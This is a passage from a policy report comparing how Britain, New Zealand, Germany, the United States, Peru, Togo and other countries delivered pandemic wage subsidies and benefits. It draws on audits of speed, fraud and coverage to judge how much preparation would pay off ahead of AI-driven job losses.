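Policy and data are also harder to separate than the table suggests. HMRC could have let directors certify their own earnings. It later considered this and advised against it because of the risk of fraud, and the government agreed. The missing data therefore excluded directors only because of a decision not to pay claims that HMRC could not check. New Zealand, which was more willing to take applicants at their word, covered employees and the self-employed in one scheme.

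Up-to-date records made a large difference to people whose circumstances had changed. When the government extended furlough in November 2020, it moved the payroll cut-off to the end of October, so people hired over the summer could qualify. It moved the date again the following spring, which brought in 2.6 million more employees. People who had become self-employed in the summer of 2019 had to wait for the fourth grant, covering February to April 2021, because HMRC needed their 2019–20 tax returns. The National Audit Office's *Delivery of employment support schemes in response to the Covid-19 pandemic* (2022) gives these dates. HMRC invited about 500,000 newly eligible people to claim the last two grants, but only around a third did.

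Lucky timing limited the damage, because the lockdown began less than two months after the January deadline for tax returns. If it had begun in the autumn, the newest records would have been much older and more of the self-employed would have had none. HMRC had planned to collect quarterly reports from the self-employed by April 2019, but by 2020 it had postponed this until April 2023. A government preparing for AI-driven job losses would face a similar gap, because many of the people it most needs to find are between contracts, newly self-employed or never hired, and payroll data miss all of them.

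### New Zealand reused its earthquake subsidy

New Zealand's Cabinet agreed to a 12-week wage subsidy on 16 March 2020. Employers could apply the next day, and the Ministry of Social Development, the country's benefits agency, approved its first payment that day. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Management of the Wage Subsidy Scheme* (2021) reports an average of three and a half days from application to payment across three stages of the scheme. The average was 4.25 days in the first and busiest stage, when the ministry missed its five-day target in some weeks, and 1.8 days in the third stage, in August and September.

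New Zealand's scheme was fast partly because of its design. Britain paid a percentage of each person's past wages, so someone had to calculate each amount. New Zealand paid NZ$585.80 a week for anyone who worked at least 20 hours and NZ$350 for anyone who worked fewer, in one lump sum for the whole period. Employers did not have to prove that they qualified. They ticked a box to declare, among other things, that their revenue had fallen or would fall by at least 30% over a month because of Covid-19.

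Officials called this a "high-trust" approach, and the government had used it before, in wage subsidies after the Canterbury and Kaikōura earthquakes. Those schemes were much smaller, covered only parts of the country and were open only to businesses of a certain size. But because the ministry had run them, it knew its payment software was adequate and secure, and it had experience matching applications against other agencies' records. Ministers and senior officials chose the ministry to run the new scheme only two days before it opened.

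Cabinet had not required any checks before payment, but the ministry decided to compare each application with the records of Inland Revenue, the tax department. It confirmed that the business had a valid tax number and that the number of employees matched. Staff first did this by telephone and email, and later through a portal that gave them direct access to the records. An emergency information-sharing code from 2013 initially provided the legal authority. The ministry turned down tens of thousands of applications because the details did not match. The Auditor-General judged these checks generally robust.

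The ministry received more than 70,000 applications for the scheme on one day and paid out almost NZ$1.8bn on another. Every employee with a laptop who was not providing another essential service helped process applications, and on busy days more than 800 people did this work. Inland Revenue contributed nearly 200 staff at one point. Even so, the ministry answered only about 125,000 of the 146,000 calls it received about the scheme up to October.

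The ministry put some benefit-fraud investigations on hold and expected 40 to 50 of its benefit-fraud staff to spend another 12 to 18 months on subsidy cases. The agencies involved could not readily say what the scheme had cost to run. This matters when valuing standby capacity, because a budget shows no cost for borrowed staff even though their ordinary work goes undone.

The earthquake system also suited the pandemic well. An earthquake and a lockdown both interrupt work that employers expect to resume, so officials could reuse the rules as well as the software. After permanent job losses, they could reuse only the software, the tax matching and their experience.

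### Germany and the comparison of countries

Germany already had a short-time work scheme, Kurzarbeit, that was permanently open to firms that cut hours, even to zero. It had used the scheme on a large scale in the 2009 recession, so it did not have to design a new one in 2020. The scheme covered pay lost from 1 March, up to the equivalent of about £3,385 a month per worker, a third more than the British cap. By August 2020 the Federal Employment Agency, which runs Kurzarbeit, expected the extra claims to cost about €30bn over the year, according to figures the National Audit Office obtained from Germany's federal auditors.

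The British auditors contacted 20 national audit institutions to check whether countries like Germany had moved faster. Most of the countries had started their schemes sooner than Britain, and almost all had arrangements they could adapt. The published comparison covers nine of the countries.

| Country | Scheme before 2020 | Main response in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Sweden | Short-time work | The existing scheme |
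| Denmark | Short-time work | A new short-time work scheme |
| Canada, United States | Short-time work | New wage subsidies |
| Ireland, Netherlands | Short-time work | New wage subsidies that replaced the old scheme |
| Australia | None | A new wage subsidy |
| Britain | None | A new short-time work scheme |

Unlike short-time work, a wage subsidy, as the auditors use the term, pays for hours employees work or tops up the earnings of people on reduced hours.

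Eight of the nine countries had a scheme to adapt, but five of those eight set up a new one. This complicates the lesson that existing schemes make governments fast. The existing schemes may have helped those five by providing trained staff, a list of employers or a habit of cooperation between agencies, but their rules evidently did not meet the countries' needs. In the valuation formula, fit was well below one even for countries that had prepared for a fall in working hours and faced a temporary shock.

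The comparison is also limited because it records when each government announced its scheme, passed it into law and opened it to applicants, but not when workers received money. A permanent scheme can open on the first day of a crisis and still build up a long queue, as New Zealand's staffing figures suggest. Germany's example is therefore good evidence that a law already in force removes the delay of designing a scheme, but much weaker evidence of how quickly firms there were paid.

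### What paying first cost

HMRC listed 42 possible safeguards for the furlough scheme and had 24 working at launch. It left out a full check of the amounts that employers claimed for each worker, although its internal auditors had warned before launch that such checks were critical. Small employers did not have to state the amount per worker. HMRC allowed three days to process a furlough claim, compared with the 22 it allows for tax credits and child benefit. It also lacked the power to recover overpayments until July 2020. HMRC assumed in its planning that fraud and error would take between 5% and 10% of the money.

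The final estimate is at the bottom of that range. HM Treasury and HMRC put fraud and error at 5.1% of spending, or £3.5bn, with a plausible range of £2.0bn to £5.4bn. Tax credits have had a rate of around 5% in recent years. The two rates are hard to compare exactly, but their similarity suggests that haste did less harm than officials had feared. HMRC says fraud was kept down by its checks before payment and its rule that only people with existing tax records could benefit. That rule also excluded people in genuine need who had no up-to-date record.

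The estimate is weakest for claims for staff who were still working, which made up most of the fraud and error. In 2022 HMRC put the cost of these claims at £2.3bn. HMRC knew that inspecting a random sample of claims would catch few such cases, so it relied on surveys instead. Most of the surveys found that between 9% and 26% of furloughed employees had worked, and one found 63%. HMRC settled on 20%. All the surveys covered March to June 2020, and HMRC assumed the result also applied to the remaining 15 months. The National Audit Office also doubted the estimate of £100m for organised crime, which rested on the opinions of HMRC's own counter-fraud staff.

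Better preparation might not have prevented employers from claiming for furloughed employees who were still working, because payroll reports show what people earned, not whether they worked. One inexpensive safeguard was to tell employees that their employer had claimed for them. In spring 2020 HMRC considered this unrealistic given the numbers involved, and it decided against publishing employers' names for fear of deterring honest claims. It adopted both measures in early 2021, after criticism from the auditors and a parliamentary committee. Governments can prepare such notices before an emergency.

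The self-employed scheme avoided this problem by letting claimants carry on working. For 2020–21, HMRC estimated its fraud and error at 3.2%, against 5.3% for furlough. Claimants' trading profits rose by 14% on average, including the grants, and about £3.5bn of the first three grants went to people whose turnover had gone up. These payments broke no rule, so estimates of improper payments exclude them, which means a government can lower its error rate by loosening the rules.

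Furlough grants also went to firms that may not have needed them. HM Treasury and HMRC estimate this waste at £3.3bn, using a narrow definition. They counted only employers that would neither have closed nor made more redundancies without the scheme, and whose sales had not fallen, or that had stopped trading for reasons unrelated to the pandemic. An earlier survey found that 15% of firms using the scheme had seen no fall in sales, which would correspond to about £6.5bn of the spending up to October 2020. But many of those firms said they would have cut jobs or closed without the grants.

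Many other countries limited this waste by asking employers from the outset to declare a loss of revenue. Britain first applied a measurable test to the self-employed in July 2021, when it offered a smaller grant to people whose turnover had fallen by less than 30%. Take-up dropped from 58% to 38%, and the grant cost £2.5bn less than it would have at the earlier rate. The economy had also reopened by then, so the test accounts for only part of the saving. HMRC estimated that false declarations added £170m to £200m of fraud and error. Even if the test accounted for only a fifth of the saving, or £500m, it would have saved more than it added in fraud and error.

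Such tests work only if someone can check them. New Zealand also required firms to have taken "active steps" to reduce the effects of the pandemic, such as talking to their bank, but it never defined the phrase and did not ask applicants what they had done. The Office of the Auditor-General concluded that nobody could now establish whether firms had complied. It was also unconvinced by the ministry's reviews after payment, most of which were phone calls that involved no documents.

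Publicity seems to have helped, though. The ministry published the names of some recipients, and by March 2021 employers had returned NZ$726m, about 5% of the total, almost all of it voluntarily. Britain had over £1bn in voluntary repayments and disclosures by 2023, about 1.5% of a much larger total. New Zealand's higher rate may mean that its pressure was more effective, or that more of its original payments were wrong.

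Correcting errors was the hardest step to improvise. HMRC could build the software in a month, but it estimated that recruiting and training new staff for complex investigations would take up to 18 months. It therefore planned to move 500 people from tax work, who would recover about £275m but forgo £100m to £200m in tax revenue. A later, larger taskforce also fell short of its target. Trained investigators may be the part of standby capacity most worth preparing in advance, because they take the longest to replace and have useful work to do in the meantime.

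### The estimate of jobs saved

The government's evaluation concludes that furlough directly protected about 4 million jobs. The evaluators had to guess what would have happened without it, and they used two methods to do so.

One analysis of Britain's furlough scheme compared people who had started a job just before a payroll cut-off date, and so qualified, with similar people who had started slightly too late. In January 2021, after the scheme's extension, employment was 1.5 percentage points higher in the eligible group. The gap is small because most people in both groups were never furloughed. About 29% of the eligible group were on furlough at some point, compared with 19% of the other group. A ten-point difference in furlough therefore produced a 1.5-point difference in employment, which implies that furlough raised a person's chance of being in work by roughly 15 points. The evaluation's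 own estimate is 16 points. Applying that estimate to the 1.9 million jobs that joined the scheme in that period gives about 300,000 jobs saved. The same reasoning gives 3.4 million for spring 2020, when the effect was far stronger, for a total of 3.7 million.

This is a careful design, but it measures the effect on people who had only just been hired. Firms often let their newest staff go first, so the method may overstate the effect on longer-serving employees. It also leaves out jobs that survived because the scheme kept a whole firm from closing, which pushes the estimate down.

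The other method was a survey of employers, who said how many more staff they would have dismissed without the grants and whether they would have closed. About 20% of users, or some 250,000 employers, said they would have closed permanently. Firms that received public money have some reason to call it essential. But the two methods have different weaknesses and give similar results, so an estimate of around 4 million protected jobs is reasonable. The £70bn of grants then amounts to £17,500 for each job protected.

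The evaluation also estimates that the furlough scheme had a net benefit to society of £50bn, or roughly £4 of benefit for each £1 of cost. The departments that designed and ran the scheme wrote the evaluation, although outside economists reviewed the draft. A bigger limitation for this report is that the evaluation compares the scheme with having no scheme at all, so the £50bn does not measure what a prepared scheme would have added to the improvised one that Britain ran.

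### Judging preparation without a control group

Comparing countries is a poor way to estimate how Britain would have fared in March 2020 with a furlough scheme already in place, because countries with permanent schemes also have different labour laws, benefit systems and relations between employers and the state. In the auditors' sample, only Australia and Britain lacked a scheme to adapt, and two cases are too few to separate the effect of preparation from that of other differences between countries.

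Comparisons within one country are more informative because the shock and the politics are the same. New Zealand considered having Inland Revenue, its tax department, run the wage subsidy instead of the benefits ministry. Inland Revenue had suitable functions, but it was replacing its computer systems and was about to take them offline. The Office of the Auditor-General found that it would have needed many weeks to start paying, while the ministry was ready almost immediately. This is about as close as the audits come to comparing the same country with and without usable capacity. However, the comparison relies on a judgement about something that never happened, and Inland Revenue's trouble was partly bad timing. The case also shows that upgrading an agency's systems can temporarily reduce its capacity.

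Britain's tax authority took 31 days to open the furlough scheme, which used payroll data, and 48 days to open the self-employed scheme, which used annual tax returns. The second scheme took longer partly because officials worked on furlough first and partly because it had more safeguards. Payroll data had a clearer advantage in coverage, because new employees could join within months, while new traders waited more than a year.

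The British and New Zealand records suggest that a tested benefit system saves about a month when a country already has good tax records, the smallest time saving in the earlier worked example. A country without payroll data would save more by building the full set, but Britain's experience supports having the data first.

A month's delay may also have mattered less for furlough than it would for people who have lost their jobs. Because claims could be backdated to 1 March, British employers could furlough staff as soon as the scheme was announced and pay them from their own funds until the grant arrived. The promise of the grant therefore helped keep people employed before the government paid anything, though the number of employees on British payrolls still fell by half a million between March and April. A worker whose job AI has eliminated would have no employer to advance her wages and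 would have to live on her savings for the same five weeks.

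## The record of United States unemployment benefits in the pandemic

The United States also subsidised wages in 2020, but it relied far more than Britain on unemployment insurance (UI). Weekly new claims rose from 211,000 to 6.6 million as the shutdowns began, according to Evermore's *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), a brief for the workers' rights group NELP. The previous record, set in October 1982, was 695,000. *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance* (2022), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives a slightly lower peak of about 6.2 million, in the week ending 4 April. Florida received 1.9 million regular claims from March to May, against 73,000 in the same months of 2019.

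Evermore writes that nearly every state computer system crashed in April 2020. The exceptions included both new and old systems. Massachusetts had moved its system to cloud servers in 2017, and officials there told GAO that it never crashed (*Unemployment Insurance*, 2022). Arizona still ran an old mainframe, but after claims surged in the 2007–09 recession it had gained the ability to add server capacity automatically, which prevented interruptions.

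States found it harder to add staff than servers. Twelve large states averaged 816 UI employees each before the pandemic and about 3,000 by the end of July, almost half of them contractors. Louisiana cut its usual six months of training to one week. Minnesota calculated from the Labor Department's staffing formula that it needed about 4,000 people, which its officials considered impractical.

### Three programmes added to an old one

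Many people who lost work in 2020 did not qualify for regular unemployment insurance. In 2019, 28% of unemployed Americans received it, and before the pandemic the share ranged from 57% in Massachusetts to 9% in Mississippi, according to CBPP's *CARES Act Measures Strengthening Unemployment Insurance Should Continue While Need Remains*. On 27 March 2020, the CARES Act became law and added three federal programmes for the states to run. The average launch times come from the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2021).

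| Programme | What it added | Average days from the law to a state's first payment |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Pandemic Unemployment Compensation (the top-up) | $600 a week for anyone on UI, until the end of July 2020 | 25 |
| Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) | Up to 39 weeks of benefits for the self-employed, contractors and people with short work histories | 38 |
| Pandemic Emergency Unemployment Compensation (the extra weeks) | Up to 13 more weeks for people who had used up their regular benefits | 50 |

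After the first top-up lapsed, a presidential memorandum used disaster funds to fill part of the gap until Congress revived the top-up at $300 in December 2020. Congress also later extended PUA and the extra weeks of benefits. All three programs ended in September 2021.

States had paid a weekly supplement and extra weeks of benefits after the 2007–09 recession, and four of the six states GAO interviewed reused the code. States had no earlier code to reuse for PUA, because no nationwide programme had ever covered the self-employed. The extra weeks still started last. Few people had run out of regular benefits by April, so states probably had little reason to launch that programme first.

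### Why everyone received $600

In the Senate debate on the CARES Act, 47 Republicans voted to cap benefits at a person's previous earnings. According to the Senate Republican Policy Committee's *Helping Unemployed Americans* (2020), the states said they would need six to eight months to set up their systems for a cap but could start a flat payment sooner. This evidence is strong because the committee's party wanted the cap. Reuters' *Aging tech means raises for some Americans who lose jobs* (2020), published the day the bill became law, gives the same reason for the flat payment. More than half the states still relied on mainframes running COBOL, a programming language from 1959.

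The mainframes already calculated a different payment for each worker under regular UI, so Reuters overstated the problem in reporting that they could not. The difficulty was adding a second formula to old code quickly. Even a flat $25 supplement in 2009 had forced many states to set up separate payment systems.

The estimate of six to eight months came from the agencies that would have had to do the work, and nobody tested it, but later experience makes it believable. In December 2020 Congress offered an extra $100 a week to people who had both wages and self-employment income. To pay it, states had to check a second kind of earnings, and by February 2022 some of the states that had signed up still had not begun paying.

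Congress set the weekly supplement at $600 because that amount, added to the average state benefit, would replace the average worker's entire wage. But a flat sum replaces a larger share of a low wage than of a high one. For example, a worker who had earned $500 a week and qualified for a $250 state benefit would get $850 with the supplement, or 170% of her old pay. A worker who had earned $1,600 and received a state maximum of $500 would get $1,100, or 69%.

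Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra, economists at the University of Chicago, estimated that 68% of eligible workers would receive more in benefits than they had lost in earnings, and that the median worker would receive 134% of previous earnings. The top-up, the crudest of the three programmes, accounted for $279bn of the $360bn that states reported paying under all three by the end of September 2020. If states had programmed and tested a cap beforehand, Congress could have chosen the amount on its merits.

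### A disaster programme as a template

Congress needed rules for paying PUA to people whom the ordinary wage records missed, and it borrowed them from Disaster Unemployment Assistance (DUA). DUA is a standing programme for workers outside regular UI who lose their jobs because of a disaster that the president has declared, such as a hurricane. The CARES Act applied the DUA regulations to PUA except where they conflicted with the Act. The Labor Department told states to use DUA's application, weekly certification and other procedures as far as possible.

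Reusing code from Disaster Unemployment Assistance (DUA) saved some work. Louisiana, New York and North Dakota did this and made their first Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) payments after 17, 10 and 33 days respectively, according to the inspector general. Arizona hired a company to build a new system and took 45 days. Four states are too few to show that reusing code sped up payments, and New York and North Dakota still had to design the PUA application themselves.

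The template also included rules that did not suit the new programme, and others that states misread. DUA's minimum benefit changes every quarter, so several states updated the PUA minimum every quarter too. Evermore explains that they should have kept using the amount published at the start of the pandemic. Anyone who received a higher minimum was therefore technically overpaid.

In a second misunderstanding, several states asked applicants only once whether Covid-19 was the reason they were out of work. In the autumn of 2020 the Labor Department told these states that they needed a reason for every week, so they had to go back to everyone who had received PUA that year. States had to treat people who did not reply as overpaid, even if the request had never reached them.

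In October 2020, states began sending overpayment notices, many of them to people whose payments had been correct apart from an administrative detail. States might ordinarily have forgiven these debts, but Disaster Unemployment Assistance (DUA) allows no waiver of overpayments, and Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) inherited the ban. Congress permitted waivers that December, but guidance issued the following May allowed states to waive debts in bulk only if they had used the wrong minimum benefit or confused gross with net earnings.

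Every state joined a letter asking Congress to forgive overpayments that did not involve fraud, according to Lake County News' *California furthers efforts to help claimants overpaid federal benefits*. Later federal guidance allowed forgiveness of more overpayments caused by the states' own mistakes, such as miscalculating a benefit from correct proof of earnings. Colorado forgave $1.4m that 9,000 people owed, or about $156 each, after admitting that its forms had confused gig workers.

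The total across all UI programmes was far larger. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found that 47 state agencies had reported waiving $10.9bn, and the true figure was probably much higher. Some states forgave too much. Michigan, for example, waived an estimated 17,833 debts that it had already confirmed as fraudulent.

Disaster Unemployment Assistance (DUA), the template for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), lets a state pay at once on an applicant's own statement, but the applicant must then send documents proving past work within 21 days. The inspector general argued in May 2020 that this requirement also applied to PUA. The Labor Department disagreed, and for nine months states paid claimants who had shown no evidence of earnings. Congress made documents mandatory in December 2020. The auditors selected 40 claims made after that change and found that 18 lacked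 the documents.

DUA claims normally follow a local disaster, so a state can correct a misread rule by contacting a modest number of people. But states and territories received 8 million PUA applications by the end of May 2020. A lawyer and a caseworker could have gone through the DUA regulations beforehand and listed those unsuitable for a national emergency. Such a list is among the cheapest preparations a government can make, and it needs revising only when the regulations change. Requiring claimants to certify a cause every week would work even worse in an AI shock, because it is hard to attribute layoffs to AI.

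### How quickly the states paid

The Labor Department expects states to pay 87% of new regular claimants within 14 or 21 days, depending on whether the state has a waiting week. Only 5 of 53 state agencies did so in the year to March 2021, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2022). Minnesota paid 90% on time, Ohio 43%, Florida 39% and Hawaii 30%. At least 6.2 million people waited a month or more.

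States launched the new programmes anywhere from 3 to 111 days after the law passed.

| State | Benefit system in 2020 | Days to first PUA payment | Days to first top-up | Days to first extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Old, replacement planned | 6 | 9 | 20 |
| New York | Replacement under way | 10 | 10 | 17 |
| Louisiana | Modernised | 17 | 17 | 49 |
| Massachusetts | Modernised | 27 | 53 | 12 |
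| Arizona | Old, replacement planned | 45 | 17 | 73 |
| Wisconsin | Old, replacement planned | 56 | 33 | 90 |
| Nevada | Modernised | 60 | 18 | 45 |

These dates come from the states, and they sometimes conflict. GAO dates New York's first PUA payment a week later than the inspector general does. The dates also make states that began by paying only a few claims look faster than they were. New York paid about 7,000 people their first PUA benefit in April and 568,000 in May. Wisconsin started on 21 May but had paid fewer than 1,000 people by the end of the month, because its staff reviewed every application by hand. New York and North Dakota accepted applicants' own statements and did more of their checking afterwards.

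States with modernised systems launched PUA 8 days sooner on average than those still planning to modernise, and the extra weeks 15 days sooner. They were no faster with the top-up. The gains are partly due to the US Virgin Islands, which took 101 days to launch both programmes. Without it, the advantage shrinks to about 5 days for PUA and 12 or 13 for the extra weeks. An expert told Governing that some of the first states to pay were running old COBOL programs. Modernisation may well be worthwhile for other reasons, but in 2020 it sped up these launches by about one or two weeks at most.

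### How much went to fraud

Estimates of the fraud have grown. In December 2022 GAO put it at more than $60bn by applying the lowest plausible fraud rate for regular UI to pandemic spending. The Labor Department's inspector general raised the figure to $76bn two months later. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) then estimated $100bn to $135bn, or 11% to 15% of all benefits paid, using a sample of payments and a statistical model of fraud risk. According to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023), the Labor Department replied that the model "likely overestimates" the fraud and criticised the sampling, but did not dispute that fraud had been widespread early on.

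The inspector general's close examination of four states only weakly supports the higher range. It found a fraud rate of 13.8% in PUA and the top-up between March and September 2020, compared with a usual 2.8%. But the auditors chose those states partly because they looked risky, and the estimate rests on 25 suspect claims out of 214. The rate ranged from 19.2% in California to 2.2% in Kentucky. Kentucky was one of the first states to launch PUA, and did so on an old system, so an early start did not necessarily mean heavy fraud. But it was the worst of the four at paying PUA claimants on time.

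Improper payments were more common than fraud, but many were not losses. The same audit classed 42.4% of the money as improper, and the Labor Department's estimate for PUA is 35.9%. Michigan's rate was 67.9%, mainly because its form omitted a required question on whether applicants were able and available to work. By the time federal officials told the state about the omission, it had paid out about $4.6bn. Only 3.9% of the money in Michigan's sample went to likely fraudsters, so most of the money probably went to people who would have given a satisfactory answer.

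Simple checks would have stopped some of the fraud. The inspector general found that more than $16bn paid from March to October 2020 went to claims with Social Security numbers that belonged to dead people or federal prisoners, appeared on claims in several states, or were linked to suspicious email accounts. Finding such numbers takes little more than comparing lists. But 40% of states had skipped matches that federal rules required, and 54% of states that answered a later survey had suspended some anti-fraud work to pay faster.

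States had also moved the staff who normally did such checks to processing claims. Florida later estimated that stricter identity checks had saved it $23bn, and Arizona claimed $40bn. Arizona's figure is hard to believe, because PUA cost $131bn nationwide.

By the time of GAO's 2023 estimate, states had identified $5.3bn of fraud and recovered $1.2bn of it, about 1% of what GAO thinks criminals took.

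Britain limited furlough fraud by excluding people who were missing from its tax records, but the American Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) program was largely for people missing from wage records. In the four-state sample, 22% of PUA claims were probably fraudulent, compared with under 3% of regular unemployment claims. A country without good records on the self-employed must either exclude them or accept this kind of fraud, unless it can verify identity and past earnings some other way.

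### The tax agency's direct payments

The CARES Act also gave most adults $1,200, plus $500 for each child under 17, and less to people on higher incomes. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, made its first deposits on 11 April, 15 days after the law passed. By early June it had sent about 159 million payments worth $267bn, roughly 120 million of them straight to bank accounts. It already held the details it needed from tax returns and refunds, and it had sent similar payments in 2008.

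The IRS had trouble reaching people too poor to have to file a tax return. It opened an online form for them on 10 April, but in September it was still writing to about 9 million people who might have missed a payment. It could pay Social Security pensioners without a return because another agency had their records. People often had to wait for a cheque or a prepaid card if the IRS lacked their bank details. GAO reported that nearly 1.1 million payments, worth $1.4bn, had gone to dead people by the end of April, because the IRS did not use death records to stop the first payments. These were well under 1% of the total.

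The IRS was fast partly because it did not have to check whether recipients had lost their jobs, so it also paid tens of millions of people who had not. For an unemployed worker, the $1,200 payment equalled two weeks of the $600 weekly top-up. The average state began paying the top-up just ten days after the first IRS deposits, and Kentucky began earlier. Unemployment insurance fell much further behind in the following weeks, when states had to decide claims individually.

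### What the money achieved, and what neglect cost

Evermore considers the programmes a remarkable success and says they paid 53 million people $850bn and helped the economy recover from May 2020 onward. GAO reviewed 30 studies of expanded benefits, some from the 2007–09 recession, and concluded that the expansions stabilised the economy and had only a limited effect on people's return to work.

Ganong and his co-authors provide some of the most direct evidence from the pandemic, using the JPMorgan Chase Institute's access to the bank accounts of people receiving benefits. In the spring of 2020, spending fell by about 10% among people with jobs and rose by about 10% among the unemployed once their benefits arrived. Among unemployed people whose benefits were badly delayed, spending fell by 20%, the figure used earlier to estimate the harm of waiting. This difference within the same programme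 is the strongest evidence that speed mattered.

In *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits* (2024), Ganong, Greig, Noel, Sullivan and Vavra examined whether the top-ups discouraged people from finding work. Because the top-ups were flat sums, they raised low earners' benefits by a larger percentage than high earners', and the researchers compared the two groups. They also looked at what happened when the $600 ended in July 2020 and the $300 began in January 2021. Both methods pointed to a small effect on job-finding and a large one on spending. The Congressional Budget Office had warned in June 2020 that extending the $600 would reduce employment later that year. The office was right about the direction, but the effect seems to have been modest. It could be larger when jobs are plentiful and no virus is keeping people at home.

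The less favourable reading is that the same money came late, and much of it was misdirected, because governments had neglected the system that delivered it. Evermore also holds this view, and wants Congress to reform UI itself instead of adding emergency programmes to it. Federal grants for running state UI fell by 21% between 2010 and 2019, because the formula follows the number of claims. Old computer systems also made delays in Washington worse. The Century Foundation's *Tardy stimulus action causes pandemic unemployment benefit delays* describes how many states had to reprogram their mainframes after the president signed the extension on 27 December 2020, and payments stopped for some claimants.

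The Labor Department has a reasonable defence. It told the auditors that even a swift launch of a new benefit normally takes 30 to 48 months, and that states had launched three within about two months while claims rose tenfold. No affordable level of preparation would have kept enough trained staff on hand for that surge. The state comparisons suggest that replacing old computers would have sped up payments less than Evermore's account implies.

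Neglect of UI systems probably did more harm through fraud than through delays. If the usual fraud rate of 2.8% in the four audited states had applied to all $900bn of UI spending, fraud would have cost about $25bn. GAO's estimate is $75bn to $110bn higher. Preparation could not have prevented all of this extra fraud, because more money attracts more criminals. But preventing a tenth of it would have saved $7.5bn to $11bn, enough to pay for at least three years of federal grants for running UI in every state at the 2019 level. Congress provided $2bn for fraud prevention, speed and fairness in March 2021, after most of the benefits had been paid, and later took back part of the $2bn.

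## Comparisons across countries and trials in disaster relief

Every American state had wage records and a benefit system before 2020, so comparing states could not show how much a country gains from having usable records at all. Countries differ far more in their records and benefit systems. The World Bank's *The Role of Digital in the COVID-19 Social Assistance Response* (2022) covers 178 pandemic programmes in 85 countries. According to a World Bank article on the study, countries with digital databases and trusted data sharing between agencies reached 51% of their people on average, compared with 16% in countries that could not use such systems to check people who registered remotely.

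### What the gap between 51% and 16% measures

The researchers combined administrative data on how each programme registered and paid people with case studies of individual countries. Coverage is the share of the population living in a household that received a payment, so one transfer to a mother of four counts as covering at least five people. It does not measure how much the household received or how soon, and it counts a single payment the same as a year of monthly ones. Gentilini (2022), in *Cash Transfers in Pandemic Times*, found that about half of new cash programmes worldwide paid only once.

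Databases plausibly helped by replacing fieldwork. Thailand asked online applicants for a national ID number and a few personal details, checked the number against several databases, and quickly approved applications from over half of its working-age population. In the Philippines, the social registry (the government's list of households that may need help) was out of date and the digital ID system was still enrolling people, so local officials had to collect data from 18 million households. Payments were late, and at least 5% of the entries were duplicates.

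Wealth explains some of the gap. Gentilini puts spending on social protection and jobs programmes in 2020 and 2021 at about $715 per person in high-income countries and $7.70 in low-income ones. A government that can spend only $7.70 per person will not be able to give half its people a useful sum, however good its records are.

One way to allow for this is to hold constant each country's average income, the depth of its 2020 recession, and whether it is in East Asia, where coverage was unusually wide. Among the 67 countries with the necessary data, this shrinks the advantage of using existing databases from 32 percentage points to about 24, with a margin of error from roughly 7 to 40. Digital ID by itself adds nothing once income is held constant, which suggests that an ID card helps only if agencies can use it to look up records.

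The adjustment doesn't account for how well the state works in general. A civil service that keeps accurate databases probably also answers its telephones and catches duplicate claims, and these abilities account for some of the 24 points. Part of the gap may also reflect how many people each government planned to help, because a government that planned to help only a small group had little reason to search its databases for new recipients.

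Gentilini found only a moderate correlation across 48 countries between the share of people in social registries and the share who received pandemic cash. Morocco and El Salvador paid a large share of their people despite having limited registries. Before the pandemic, registries in low- and middle-income countries covered about 21% of the population, mostly poor households, but lockdowns also hurt people in the middle of the income distribution. Richer countries could face the same problem in an AI shock, because their lists of benefit recipients include few office workers.

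### How many days preparation saved

Speed tests standby capacity more directly than coverage does. Across 98 programmes that paid new recipients, Gentilini found that the first payment came an average of 26 days after the announcement, with a range of 2 to 119 days.

| Type of programme | Number | Average days to first payment |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of an existing programme | 4 | 18 |
| New programme | 69 | 31 |
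| Recipients found through a social registry | 5 | 11 |
| Recipients found through other databases | 24 | 25 |
| Recipients found through new enrolment | 14 | 36 |

The differences all favour preparation, but the groups are very small (four extensions and five registry-based programmes), and the fastest new programme was two weeks faster than the fastest extension. If the 13-day advantage of existing programmes were the true saving, standby capacity in the earlier worked example would break even at a 13% yearly chance of a shock, compared with 5.6% if it saved three months.

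Many people can still be waiting long after a programme makes its first payment. Japan began paying a universal grant in May 2020, but most people received it in late June or early July, and the last payments went out in August. Large cities struggled to answer enquiries and check posted forms. Online applications took longer than postal ones because officials had not prepared the online system properly.

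Peru gives a better idea of how long a missing record delays payment. Households already in its social registry began receiving the Bono Familiar Universal, an emergency family payment, in May 2020. Households that the government first had to register received nothing until August. The shock, the agency and the benefit were the same for both groups. The gap was about three months, the same as in the worked example. Some of the delay might have remained even with a better registry, because unregistered households may have been harder to reach for other reasons, such as moving often.

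The Center for Global Development's *Digital Technology to Scale Up COVID-19 Social Assistance* also concluded from early evidence that countries with stronger digital systems generally paid sooner, but that checking applicants against several databases can cause wrongful exclusions and long delays if the databases are poor. Linking databases therefore helps only after their errors have been corrected.

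### Togo paid from a voter list

Togo had almost none of the usual preparation. *G2Px in Togo*, by Webster, Boko and Akogbeto, reports that the country had no comprehensive social registry, that few people held its national ID, and that its largest social assistance programme reached only 60,000 households. The government locked down the capital, Lomé, and three other cities on 20 March 2020, and launched a cash programme called Novissi, meaning solidarity, on 8 April.

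A small technical team built the first version of Togo's Novissi system in ten days. *Togo's Novissi Cash Transfer* (Debenedetti, 2021) describes how it worked. People dialled a short code on any mobile phone and entered their surname, voter card number and a second code printed on the card. The system looked them up in the electoral roll, which recorded where they lived and their stated occupation. If they lived in a locked-down area and had an informal occupation, it credited a mobile money account, which holds cash on a phone number without a bank. Women received about $22.50 a month and men about $20, roughly a third of the minimum wage.

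The platform crashed on its first day under 3.9 million attempted registrations, more than the number of people on the electoral roll. The ministry and the telephone companies together bought more server capacity, and within a week of the launch nearly 450,000 people had received money. By March 2021 Novissi had paid 819,972 people, about a fifth of Togo's adults. It started paying 19 days after the lockdown, while Britain took 31 days from announcing furlough to accepting claims. Togo, like New Zealand, had the easier task of paying flat amounts.

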